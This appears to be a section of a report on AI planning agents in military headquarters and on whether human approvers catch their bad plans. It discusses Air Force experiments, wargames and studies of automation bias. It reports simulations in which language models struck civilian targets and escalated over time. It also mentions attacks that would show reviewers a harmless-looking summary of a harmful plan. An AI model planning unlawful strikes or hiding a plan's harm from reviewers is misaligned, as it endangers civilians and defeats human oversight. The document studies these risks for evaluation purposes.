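### Responsibility, authority and the chance to stop

Human approval would still serve a purpose even if the approver never caught a mistake, partly because somebody has to answer for the plan. The Ministry of Defence holds that humans, as "unique moral agents", stay responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI. An inquiry can ask an officer to justify an approval and punish the officer if it was reckless, while punishing a model makes no sense.

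A plan also needs lawful authority. Soldiers have to obey an order because it comes from someone entitled to give it, and software holds no rank. Finally, waiting for approval lets a person stop a plan for reasons unrelated to its quality. A ceasefire may have started an hour ago, or the government may have decided that the crossing is no longer worth the risk.

None of this reduces the number of bad plans by itself. For example, a signature shows who authorised a convoy's route, but the route may still cross a bridge too weak to carry the vehicles.

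Critics object that responsibility without real influence only gives the organisation someone to blame. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. As the nearest human operator, they take the blame and protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. After Three Mile Island, headlines blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and the control room gave the operators false information. Similarly, American aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even when software controls it for most of the flight. An officer who had two minutes to review each plan and could not see its sources would be just as exposed to blame.

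The objection is correct about that officer. Holding the officer accountable would not make the plans safer, and it could make matters worse, because an inquiry that blames only the officer leaves the screen, the workload and the model unchanged. But this is a reason to give the approver real influence and share out the responsibility, not to remove the approver, which would leave nobody in a position to stop the plan. The Ministry of Defence states that the behaviour of AI systems is not solely the operator's responsibility, and wants named people to answer for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data. In the brigade, the supply officer would answer for ignoring a warning on the screen, and whoever designed the screen or set the workload would answer for a flaw that the officer had no way to find.

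It is less certain that blame would fall that way. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found systemic problems but still stressed the operators' failures. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer in that case, but the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A disastrous military operation may be in the news within hours. A fair inquiry would then depend heavily on logs of what the approver could see when approving the plan.

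### Compared with human planners

Staff officers write bad plans too, so the right comparison for AI planning is planning by humans alone, not perfection. The Ministry of Defence accepts this kind of argument. In its example, when AI takes over route planning from people, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people did it.

The comparison has to include approval on both sides, because commanders review human plans too. Suppose that 12% of the staff's own plans are bad. The approver catches half of these, helped by knowing the officers and being able to question them, and again refuses 10% of the good plans. Of the plans approved, 7.0% are then bad. Only 10% of the agent's plans are bad, but if the approver catches just 30% of those, 8.0% of the approved plans are bad, and the headquarters would have been safer without the agent. If the approver catches 80%, the share falls to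 2.4%, and the headquarters is much safer with the agent. A trial that compared only the drafts would favor the agent in both cases.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how accurately people reviewed debt cases with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by more than a quarter. Checking court papers with an assistant's help differs from approving a plan that an agent has written, so these figures don't apply to a military headquarters. But a military trial could use the same design to compare officers working with and without the agent.

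Many headquarters may have no record of how often their staff's own plans were bad. Lee and colleagues note that developers often have to judge AI against existing human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. Without such a record, a headquarters cannot show that the agent is no worse than its staff.

Matching the human error rate may not be enough either, because a single model can repeat one mistake in every brigade that uses it, whereas ten officers will probably make different ones. A larger number of plans can also offset a lower error rate. A headquarters that carries out 100 human plans a month with a residual error rate of 7.0% carries out seven bad ones. If the agent's speed lets the headquarters carry out 300 plans at 2.4%, about seven are still bad. The extra plans may well be worth having, because troops can also die when a convoy never leaves because it has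 no plan.

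## How good are the plans that AI systems produce?

A safety case for a planning agent needs evidence that few of its plans are bad. Much of the public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, most of them from private companies, get about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews then work through simulated combat problems with and without the tools. Good results in DASH don't prove that an AI system can plan a campaign, because a battle manager makes many small plans, each in minutes, while a headquarters staff makes a few large ones over days or months.

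### DASH-1 to DASH-3

The US Air Force ran its DASH-1 experiment in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that American and Canadian staff first fought a scenario without AI, then a similar but not identical one with it. With the AI tools, they dealt with twice as many problems, such as striking a target or refuelling friendly aircraft, and produced three times as many valid solutions. They also made decisions seven times faster on average, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026). Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge of the experiment, said that the machines' errors were "on par with human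 error".

The crews worked through a whole scenario without the AI before using it, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from an easier second scenario. Practice alone could hardly explain a sevenfold gain, but the exact number is unreliable. Having half the crews start with the AI would have dealt with the problem.

DASH-2, in July 2025, had the narrower task of matching each identified target with the best available weapon system. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced thirty times as many as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

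Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same Air Force programme, was less positive. He told reporters that human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds", but that not all of the AI's plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he called the errors subtle, similar to overlooking which sensor suits the weather. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left too little time for checks, and expected later versions to do better.

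Both accounts can be true. "On par" compares the software with people, who also write plans that would fail when they are under pressure. The general was asking whether a commander could use the plans as they stood. According to the department, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. If the human staff also scored 70%, about one of their three plans would be bad on average, compared with three of the tool's ten. Somebody would then have about three times as many bad plans to find, even with the same accuracy. At 6,000 solutions an hour, a 30% failure rate would produce 1,800 bad ones every hour.

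The department added that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but that is an estimate, and the tool didn't achieve it in the experiment. The department gave no human score to compare with the 70%, so no one can check the claim of parity from its published figures.

DASH-3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans. For example, a bomber might be able to approach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and its own needs for refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official release by Henley, reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes,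 and 48% of their plans met that standard.

### How far to trust 97% against 48%

Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the team running the experiments, acknowledged that some of the conditions had helped the machines. He told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems. Most knew air operations, but the problems also included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had one hour, worked under constant pressure and used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

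People and machines received the same briefing of about twenty pages, which covered everything from the commander's intent to tables of each missile's chance of defeating a given target. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The 48% reflects how stressed people performed on unfamiliar work, using a briefing they had just read. Experienced planners would presumably do better on a familiar problem. But planners in war also face stress and unfamiliar problems, so this handicap is partly realistic.

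The preparation that the best tool needed is a bigger concern. Its developers had normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents into a form the software could use, and the tool's time of under a minute does not include this work. Staff at a headquarters with records in incompatible systems would have to repeat it whenever the records changed.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and picking the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose that seven tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time, and that the judges scored thirty plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right, which is 97%, through luck alone would be roughly three in four. Henley does not give the number of plans behind the percentages or the scores of the other tools.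 Luck of this kind could not produce a gap as wide as the one between 97% and 48%, but it could easily give a score of 97% to a tool that produces valid plans 90% of the time.

That difference affects how many bad plans get through approval. The illustrative approver in the safety case catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If 97% of a tool's plans are valid, 0.7% of the plans this approver accepts would be bad. That share rises to 2.4% if 90% of the plans are valid, and to 8.7% at the 70% from DASH-2. A headquarters would therefore need to know a tool's rate of valid plans before buying it.

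The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield or imposing a delay. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. But the mistake General Claude described after DASH-2 was a failure to match the sensor to the weather, and a few delays added by hand are a poor test of whether the new tools still made that mistake.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, or made-up outputs. This is encouraging, but a plan based only on true facts can still pick the wrong sensor. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH-3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If a plan can count as viable when a fifth of the work needs redoing, the 97% is the share of plans that were usable drafts, and a commander needs more than a usable draft before signing.

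Because the Air Force sponsored the tools, evaluated the plans and published the results, it matters how the plans were judged. The results could still be right, but Henley does not explain how the evaluators defined "viable", or whether they knew which plans came from machines. The US military ran a stricter test in an earlier experiment with several combatant commands. One team of officers planned logistics with AI, another used the traditional process, and the assessors did not know which team was which, Breaking Defense reported. DASH could adopt blind judging like this with little extra effort.

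The headline scores are for the machines' plans before human approval. DASH-2 compared human-only crews with crews that used the tools, but the accuracy figures in the department's account are for the software. Ohlund said that none of the company tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan.

### The 2026 experiments

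In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these steps in a follow-up experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

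Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had gained a week's practice. The operators also served as the expert evaluators, while the developers sat behind them and changed the tools at their request. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the evaluation weak. Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the quality of the courses of action in the second week but gives no figure. Ohlund said that initial trends mirrored the earlier successes but that data analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

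Measuring how often the whole chain produces a valid plan would be more useful than measuring any single tool, because errors accumulate. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and no tool corrects another, the final plan is right about 91% of the time (0.97³). With thirteen such steps, it is right about 67% of the time. Real tools may do better, because a later step can reject a bad input, or worse, because a single plan can cause errors in every tool that handles it.

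In September, Edwards (2026) reported on a further DASH in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew from the two services, and the scenario included logistics and changes to the rules of engagement during the fight. The laboratory's software measured each run, with and without the companies' tools, in real time. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but evaluators will find it harder to judge whether an answer is valid.

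### Whole staffs and the 36% claim

The Army has tested AI on work closer to headquarters planning. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college in which fourteen students did mission analysis the traditional way and two used AI agents. The fourteen took about five hours, or about seventy person-hours. The two took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half that time setting up the agents.

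The AI-aided pair also wrote problem and mission statements that were clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine. Writing such statements is the part of mission analysis that suits a language model best. Clear statements can still rest on the wrong facts about the enemy, and a single trial with two students can't settle whether the pair identified the right ones. The agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

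A brigade staff has used AI under more realistic pressure. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, report that their staff produced three complete brigade orders at a training centre in Louisiana, each in about 23 hours. That met the Army's rule that a headquarters should leave two-thirds of the available time to its subordinate units. The officers believe that most brigade staffs are considerably slower, but they were assessing their own work and had no second staff for comparison. The speed still makes the orders better, because battalions have no time to prepare when an order arrives late.

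The claim that AI makes mission analysis 36% faster supposedly comes from an independent test with control groups. According to *Media Monitor*, "a leading defense research organization" ran the test and found that the quality of the work was equal or higher. The digest doesn't name the organisation or describe the teams, the task or the scoring. If confirmed, the result would be the best evidence of all, but until the organisation publishes the test under its own name, the number is best treated as a claim by Scale AI, the vendor.

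The 36% saving also does not apply to planning as a whole, although Scale AI's advertisement implies that it does. If mission analysis takes a third of the total time and the other steps take as long as before, a 36% saving on that step shortens planning by 12%.

Even taken at face value, the 36% figure is far smaller than the speed-up in DASH-2, where the AI produced each COA about 400 times as fast. The speed-up was at least 19 times in DASH-3, five or six times in MASH by Captain Sochia's estimate, and two and a half times in the staff college's mission analysis. These tests differ too much for a proper comparison, but the pattern makes sense. Software can match weapons to targets in seconds once the data is ready. It speeds up setup, checking and discussion much less, and these take more time in tests that include more of a staff's real work.

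A wargame at the US Army War College shows how a plan can look good and still fail. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe the game, held on 18 July 2025, in *AI Command and Staff* (*Military Strategy Magazine*). One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but as soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan recommended a plan that seemed valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. Half an hour into play, the players realised that the plan could not work, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

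The missing resource limits are a basic failure that an agent with a solver and access to stock records should be able to catch. Wilcox and Metcalf also cite earlier experiments with Army staff in which language models were unreliable at computation, geographical reasoning and remembering long material. According to Small Wars Journal, the staff college worked around similar weaknesses in its own wargaming agent by adding a lettered and numbered grid for locations and ready-made probability tables for missiles. Such aids can make a plan much better without changing the model.

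In the second exercise, on 1 July 2025, future Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan never raised it. The exercise shows that one model, given one scenario, overlooked the same issue as its users, which is when a second opinion is most needed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude far more than the exercise can support: that generative AI is incapable of abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. The students overlooked Taiwan too, and nobody would conclude from this that people cannot reason abductively. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

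### Unlawful targets and escalation

A viable plan can still involve a war crime. Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, the principle of distinction allows armed forces to attack military targets but not civilians or civilian objects. Shelling a hospital may be feasible and may even help an operation succeed, so a plan that includes it could score well on feasibility and tactics even though it violates this principle.

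In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, three general-purpose language models. Each simulation was a fourteen-turn air conflict among six fictional nations, all controlled by the same model. On every turn, each nation chose three actions from a list of thirty, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or power plant, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran thirty simulations per model, ten in each of three regions.

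| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes varies widely from run to run, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically significant. The dual-use figures do not differ significantly between models. The region had little effect on the number of civilian strikes.

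In each simulation, six nations take three actions per turn for fourteen turns, making 252 choices. Choosing at random would produce 42 civilian strikes, so all three models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But the strikes tended to occur in the same runs. Gemini averaged 0.90 per run, with all 27 of its strikes in five of its thirty runs. For all three models, the runs with any civilian strike contained about five on average. One unlawful strike seems to make others more likely, perhaps because the other nations retaliate.

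Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, such as 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that the values are rough, but they are the same on every turn, so the rise means that, as the conflict went on, the models shifted towards targets where a strike was likely to kill more people.

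There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a planning agent. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The models acted as governments, with no commander above them. Drinkall had no human players for comparison. All three models are now out of date, and current ones could do better or worse. The study shows that this kind of failure can happen and can be measured, but finding the rate for any agent in service would require testing that agent.

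Limits on scope can solve part of the problem. Software outside the model can reject any plan that strikes a site on a list of hospitals, schools and refugee camps. This works only if the list is accurate, and it helps much less with dual-use targets, which all three models chose far more often. Whether an attack on a power plant is lawful depends on how the enemy uses the plant, what the attack would achieve and how many civilians it would harm. Someone has to make that judgement each time, and the approver cannot tell that it is needed from a plan's description as viable.

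A simpler test gives a model an unlawful order and records whether it refuses. Drinkall cites one by Mavi and colleagues (2025) and argues that refusals are useful but insufficient. A planner is more likely to ask a model to stop the enemy's reinforcements by nightfall than to bomb a hospital, and the model then has to choose the targets itself.

Tests that ask a single question also miss escalation that develops over several moves. Scale AI has a benchmark of 400 expert-written diplomatic crises that measures, among other things, how readily models favour escalation, but each crisis ends after one answer. In Drinkall's simulations, a model that looked restrained on the first turn could be choosing far more harmful strikes by the tenth. If an agent wargames COAs automatically and one model plays both sides, a tendency to escalate affects both the recommended plan and the predicted enemy response.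 An aggressive plan may then look justified because the simulated enemy is aggressive too.

The same tendency may have appeared in the War College exercise on the Chinese cyber-attack, where Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the students' final proposal. We can't call Donovan's answer a mistake without knowing which proposal was wiser, since restraint can also fail. But a commander would want to know if an agent consistently favored aggression or restraint.

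### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually gives a range of possible next words, and the surrounding software picks one partly at random. A different word early on can lead to a very different plan. In Drinkall's results, Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in about twenty of its thirty runs, although only the region of the opening crisis differed between runs.

Variation between an agent's answers is useful when a staff wants several distinct courses of action, but harmful when the agent is judging them. If an agent recommends the eastern route in the morning and the western one in the afternoon from the same records, the commander's choice may depend on when someone ran the agent. An officer who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the recommendation is firm or a near tie.

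It also means that testing takes many runs. If a model breaks a rule in a share *b* of runs, the probability that *n* independent test runs show no violation is *(1 − b)ⁿ*. A model that chooses a civilian target in one run in six, as Gemini 2.5 did, has a 16% chance of completing ten test runs without choosing one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 runs with no violation. They have to repeat the tests for each new model, and Drinkall's comparison suggests that replacing one model with another can change the risk considerably. A headquarters that has to switch suppliers in a hurry, as Indo-Pacific Command did, may not have time to repeat them.

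Setting the model's randomness to zero makes its answers much more repeatable, but rewording the question slightly can still change them. Asking several times is more informative. For example, the software could give the model the same comparison ten times, changing the order of the COAs, and show the officer that it chose the eastern route six times and the western route four. Even if all ten runs agreed, the answer could still be wrong, because they would all share any error in the records.

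## Do human approvers notice bad plans?

In experiments, people often miss errors that researchers have planted in an AI system's work, even when they check it and feel sure of the result. How often they miss them depends heavily on the error. In one test with a coding agent, people fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, doctors and cadets, none of whom had to approve a complete military plan. A headquarters therefore has to measure how often its own approvers catch errors instead of relying on rates from these studies.

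Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the War College team did when it built on Donovan's unworkable plan. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a supply officer assumes a road is safe because the agent flagged no artillery near it.

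Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than human judgment. An officer with this tendency sends back sound plans, and the staff then spends hours writing replacements that may be worse. In the safety case, automation bias lowers the catch rate, while aversion raises the share of good plans that the approver rejects. The same officer can show both, for example by trusting the agent too much on fuel and too little on the enemy.

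### Why a better agent's mistakes are harder to catch

Suppose an officer spends fifteen minutes on each plan. On average, the officer would read for two and a half hours per bad plan if one plan in ten were bad, and for fifty hours if one in two hundred were. The officer would spend nearly all of those fifty hours on plans with nothing wrong. Most people would start to read faster, and this would seem safe until the next bad plan arrived. When bad plans are rare, the officer also gets less practice at recognising them.

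Experiments with older kinds of automation fit this account. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in an AI's suggestions. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

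Part of that gap may come from how much the correct suggestions helped, since the comparison is between good and bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been with no advice.

A more accurate agent can be the safer choice even if its approver catches a smaller share of the bad plans. In the safety case's illustration, an agent writes 100 bad plans in every 1,000 drafts, and an approver who catches 80% of them lets 20 through. If a better agent writes only ten bad plans and the approver, less watchful because of the agent's record, catches 30% of them, seven get through. But the approver now stops three bad plans instead of 80, so nearly all the safety comes from the agent. A headquarters in that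 position should put its effort into testing the agent, and shouldn't describe the approver as its main safeguard.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the experiment.

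Each cadet classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. The test rounds had a time limit of ten or seven seconds, and features were partly or wholly hidden.

In eight of the nine conditions, an adviser gave an opinion after the cadet's first answer, and the cadet could then keep that answer or change it. In the ninth, the cadet received no advice and could not change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. It randomly assigned which adviser appeared and whether the advice was right.

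The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey that gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. It tested whether knowing more about AI changes how much people rely on it. After advice from an AI, people with the least AI background changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these rates measure reliance, not error. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

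For the West Point study, the researchers selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture was enough to see that the advice was wrong.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
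| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The last row is more useful for estimating a catch rate because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a member of the public.

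The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference. In the comparison group, the description of the testing had almost no effect.

The 44% in the second row of the table is poor evidence that cadets reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, which they consider just as dangerous as automation bias, citing the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. But the 516 trials in the table seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have had about 524 trials with AI advice, which is close to 516. If so, a cadet who was right, heard that the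 algorithm agreed and kept the answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

For the same reason, 8.3% is probably too low a measure of how easily wrong advice swayed the cadets. Some must have made the same mistake as the algorithm at first, so they had no correct answer to abandon. The rate would be higher among cadets who started with the right answer.

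It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher on AI background, but background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. The groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

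The larger difficulty in applying this experiment to planning agents is that its task was simpler. Cadets compared one picture with a guide to three features, while an approver reads a plan with dozens of linked claims, many of which can't be checked on the screen. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Time limits put some pressure on the cadets, but the study does not isolate the effect of haste, because every test round had a limit and the shorter limits may have coincided with the harder pictures. Nor did it reproduce exhaustion or fear. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites research showing that people defer to machines more under the kind of stress that war involves. Serving commanders also have more experience than cadets but may have had less training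 with AI.

The cadets probably also did better than approvers would because their adviser had no long record of success to make them less careful. Chance decided whether each piece of advice was right, whereas a planning agent may have been right for six months before it proposes a bad plan.

### Checking the work of language models

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, most of them older than today's language models, and found that people working with AI systems did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Approving a plan is a decision, so the result is discouraging for human approval.

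A later trial had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what the model got right, though the trial doesn't show whether they distrusted it or asked it the wrong things.

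Later trials planted errors in the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, as about 70% did. Despite the course and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT, those whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

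The closest parallel to approving an agent's plan comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

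They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). If an approver of plans did no better, 7% of the approved plans would be bad, compared with 10% of the agent's drafts, using the safety case's illustrative numbers.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the compulsory check. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases the participant tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of these 35 cases the participant looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant, and in four others the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

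In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the standard example would not necessarily reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The supply officer can similarly check whether the plan sends the heaviest truck over the weakest bridge, which is more likely to expose a bad route than reading the timetable twice.

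When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so their confidence was a poor warning. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't show that slower reviewers are better.

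Human review can work very well in some settings. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with their memory of the conversation, whereas an officer approving a route has usually not seen the road. Even clinicians have trouble with omissions, because they have to notice what is missing from the note.

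### Which remedies have worked?

One remedy is to make approvers form a judgement before they see the AI's answer. All participants in the West Point experiment did this, which may have helped keep error rates low. But no group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment cannot show whether the order made a difference.

It is still worth trying to have officers sketch a plan before they see the agent's, because an officer who has already sketched a route is more likely to notice one that the agent left out. But the officer may become attached to the sketch and reject a better plan. Sketching a resupply plan also takes more effort than classifying an aircraft, so an officer may be able to do it only for the main choices.

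The evidence on explanations is mixed, and their effect depends on their form. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Planning agents tend to present a list of courses of action, so it would be worth testing whether such lists affect officers similarly. A list might make the agent look thorough even when it omits the right answer.

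Showing reviewers an agent's assumptions has had disappointing results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A headquarters that relied on its officers' opinions would therefore probably buy such a display even if it did not make their reviews more accurate.

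In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) made some participants answer questions about an AI's plan before they could accept it. The 214 participants reviewed short plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

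The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The assumptions group accepted flawed plans significantly less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than the group with no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half those of the group with no questions. Given these mixed results, a headquarters has no good reason yet to expect that a compulsory questionnaire would help it catch more flawed plans.

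An enemy could also corrupt the explanation an agent gives for its plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. An officer who reads only the summary could approve a harmful plan without knowing it.

Training in the subject seems to help approvers more than training in AI. In the coding experiment, beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The experienced radiologists also did better than the novices, although they still followed a lot of bad advice. The best approver for a resupply plan is therefore probably someone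 who has moved convoys. Headquarters that let agents do all the planning may gradually run out of people with that experience.

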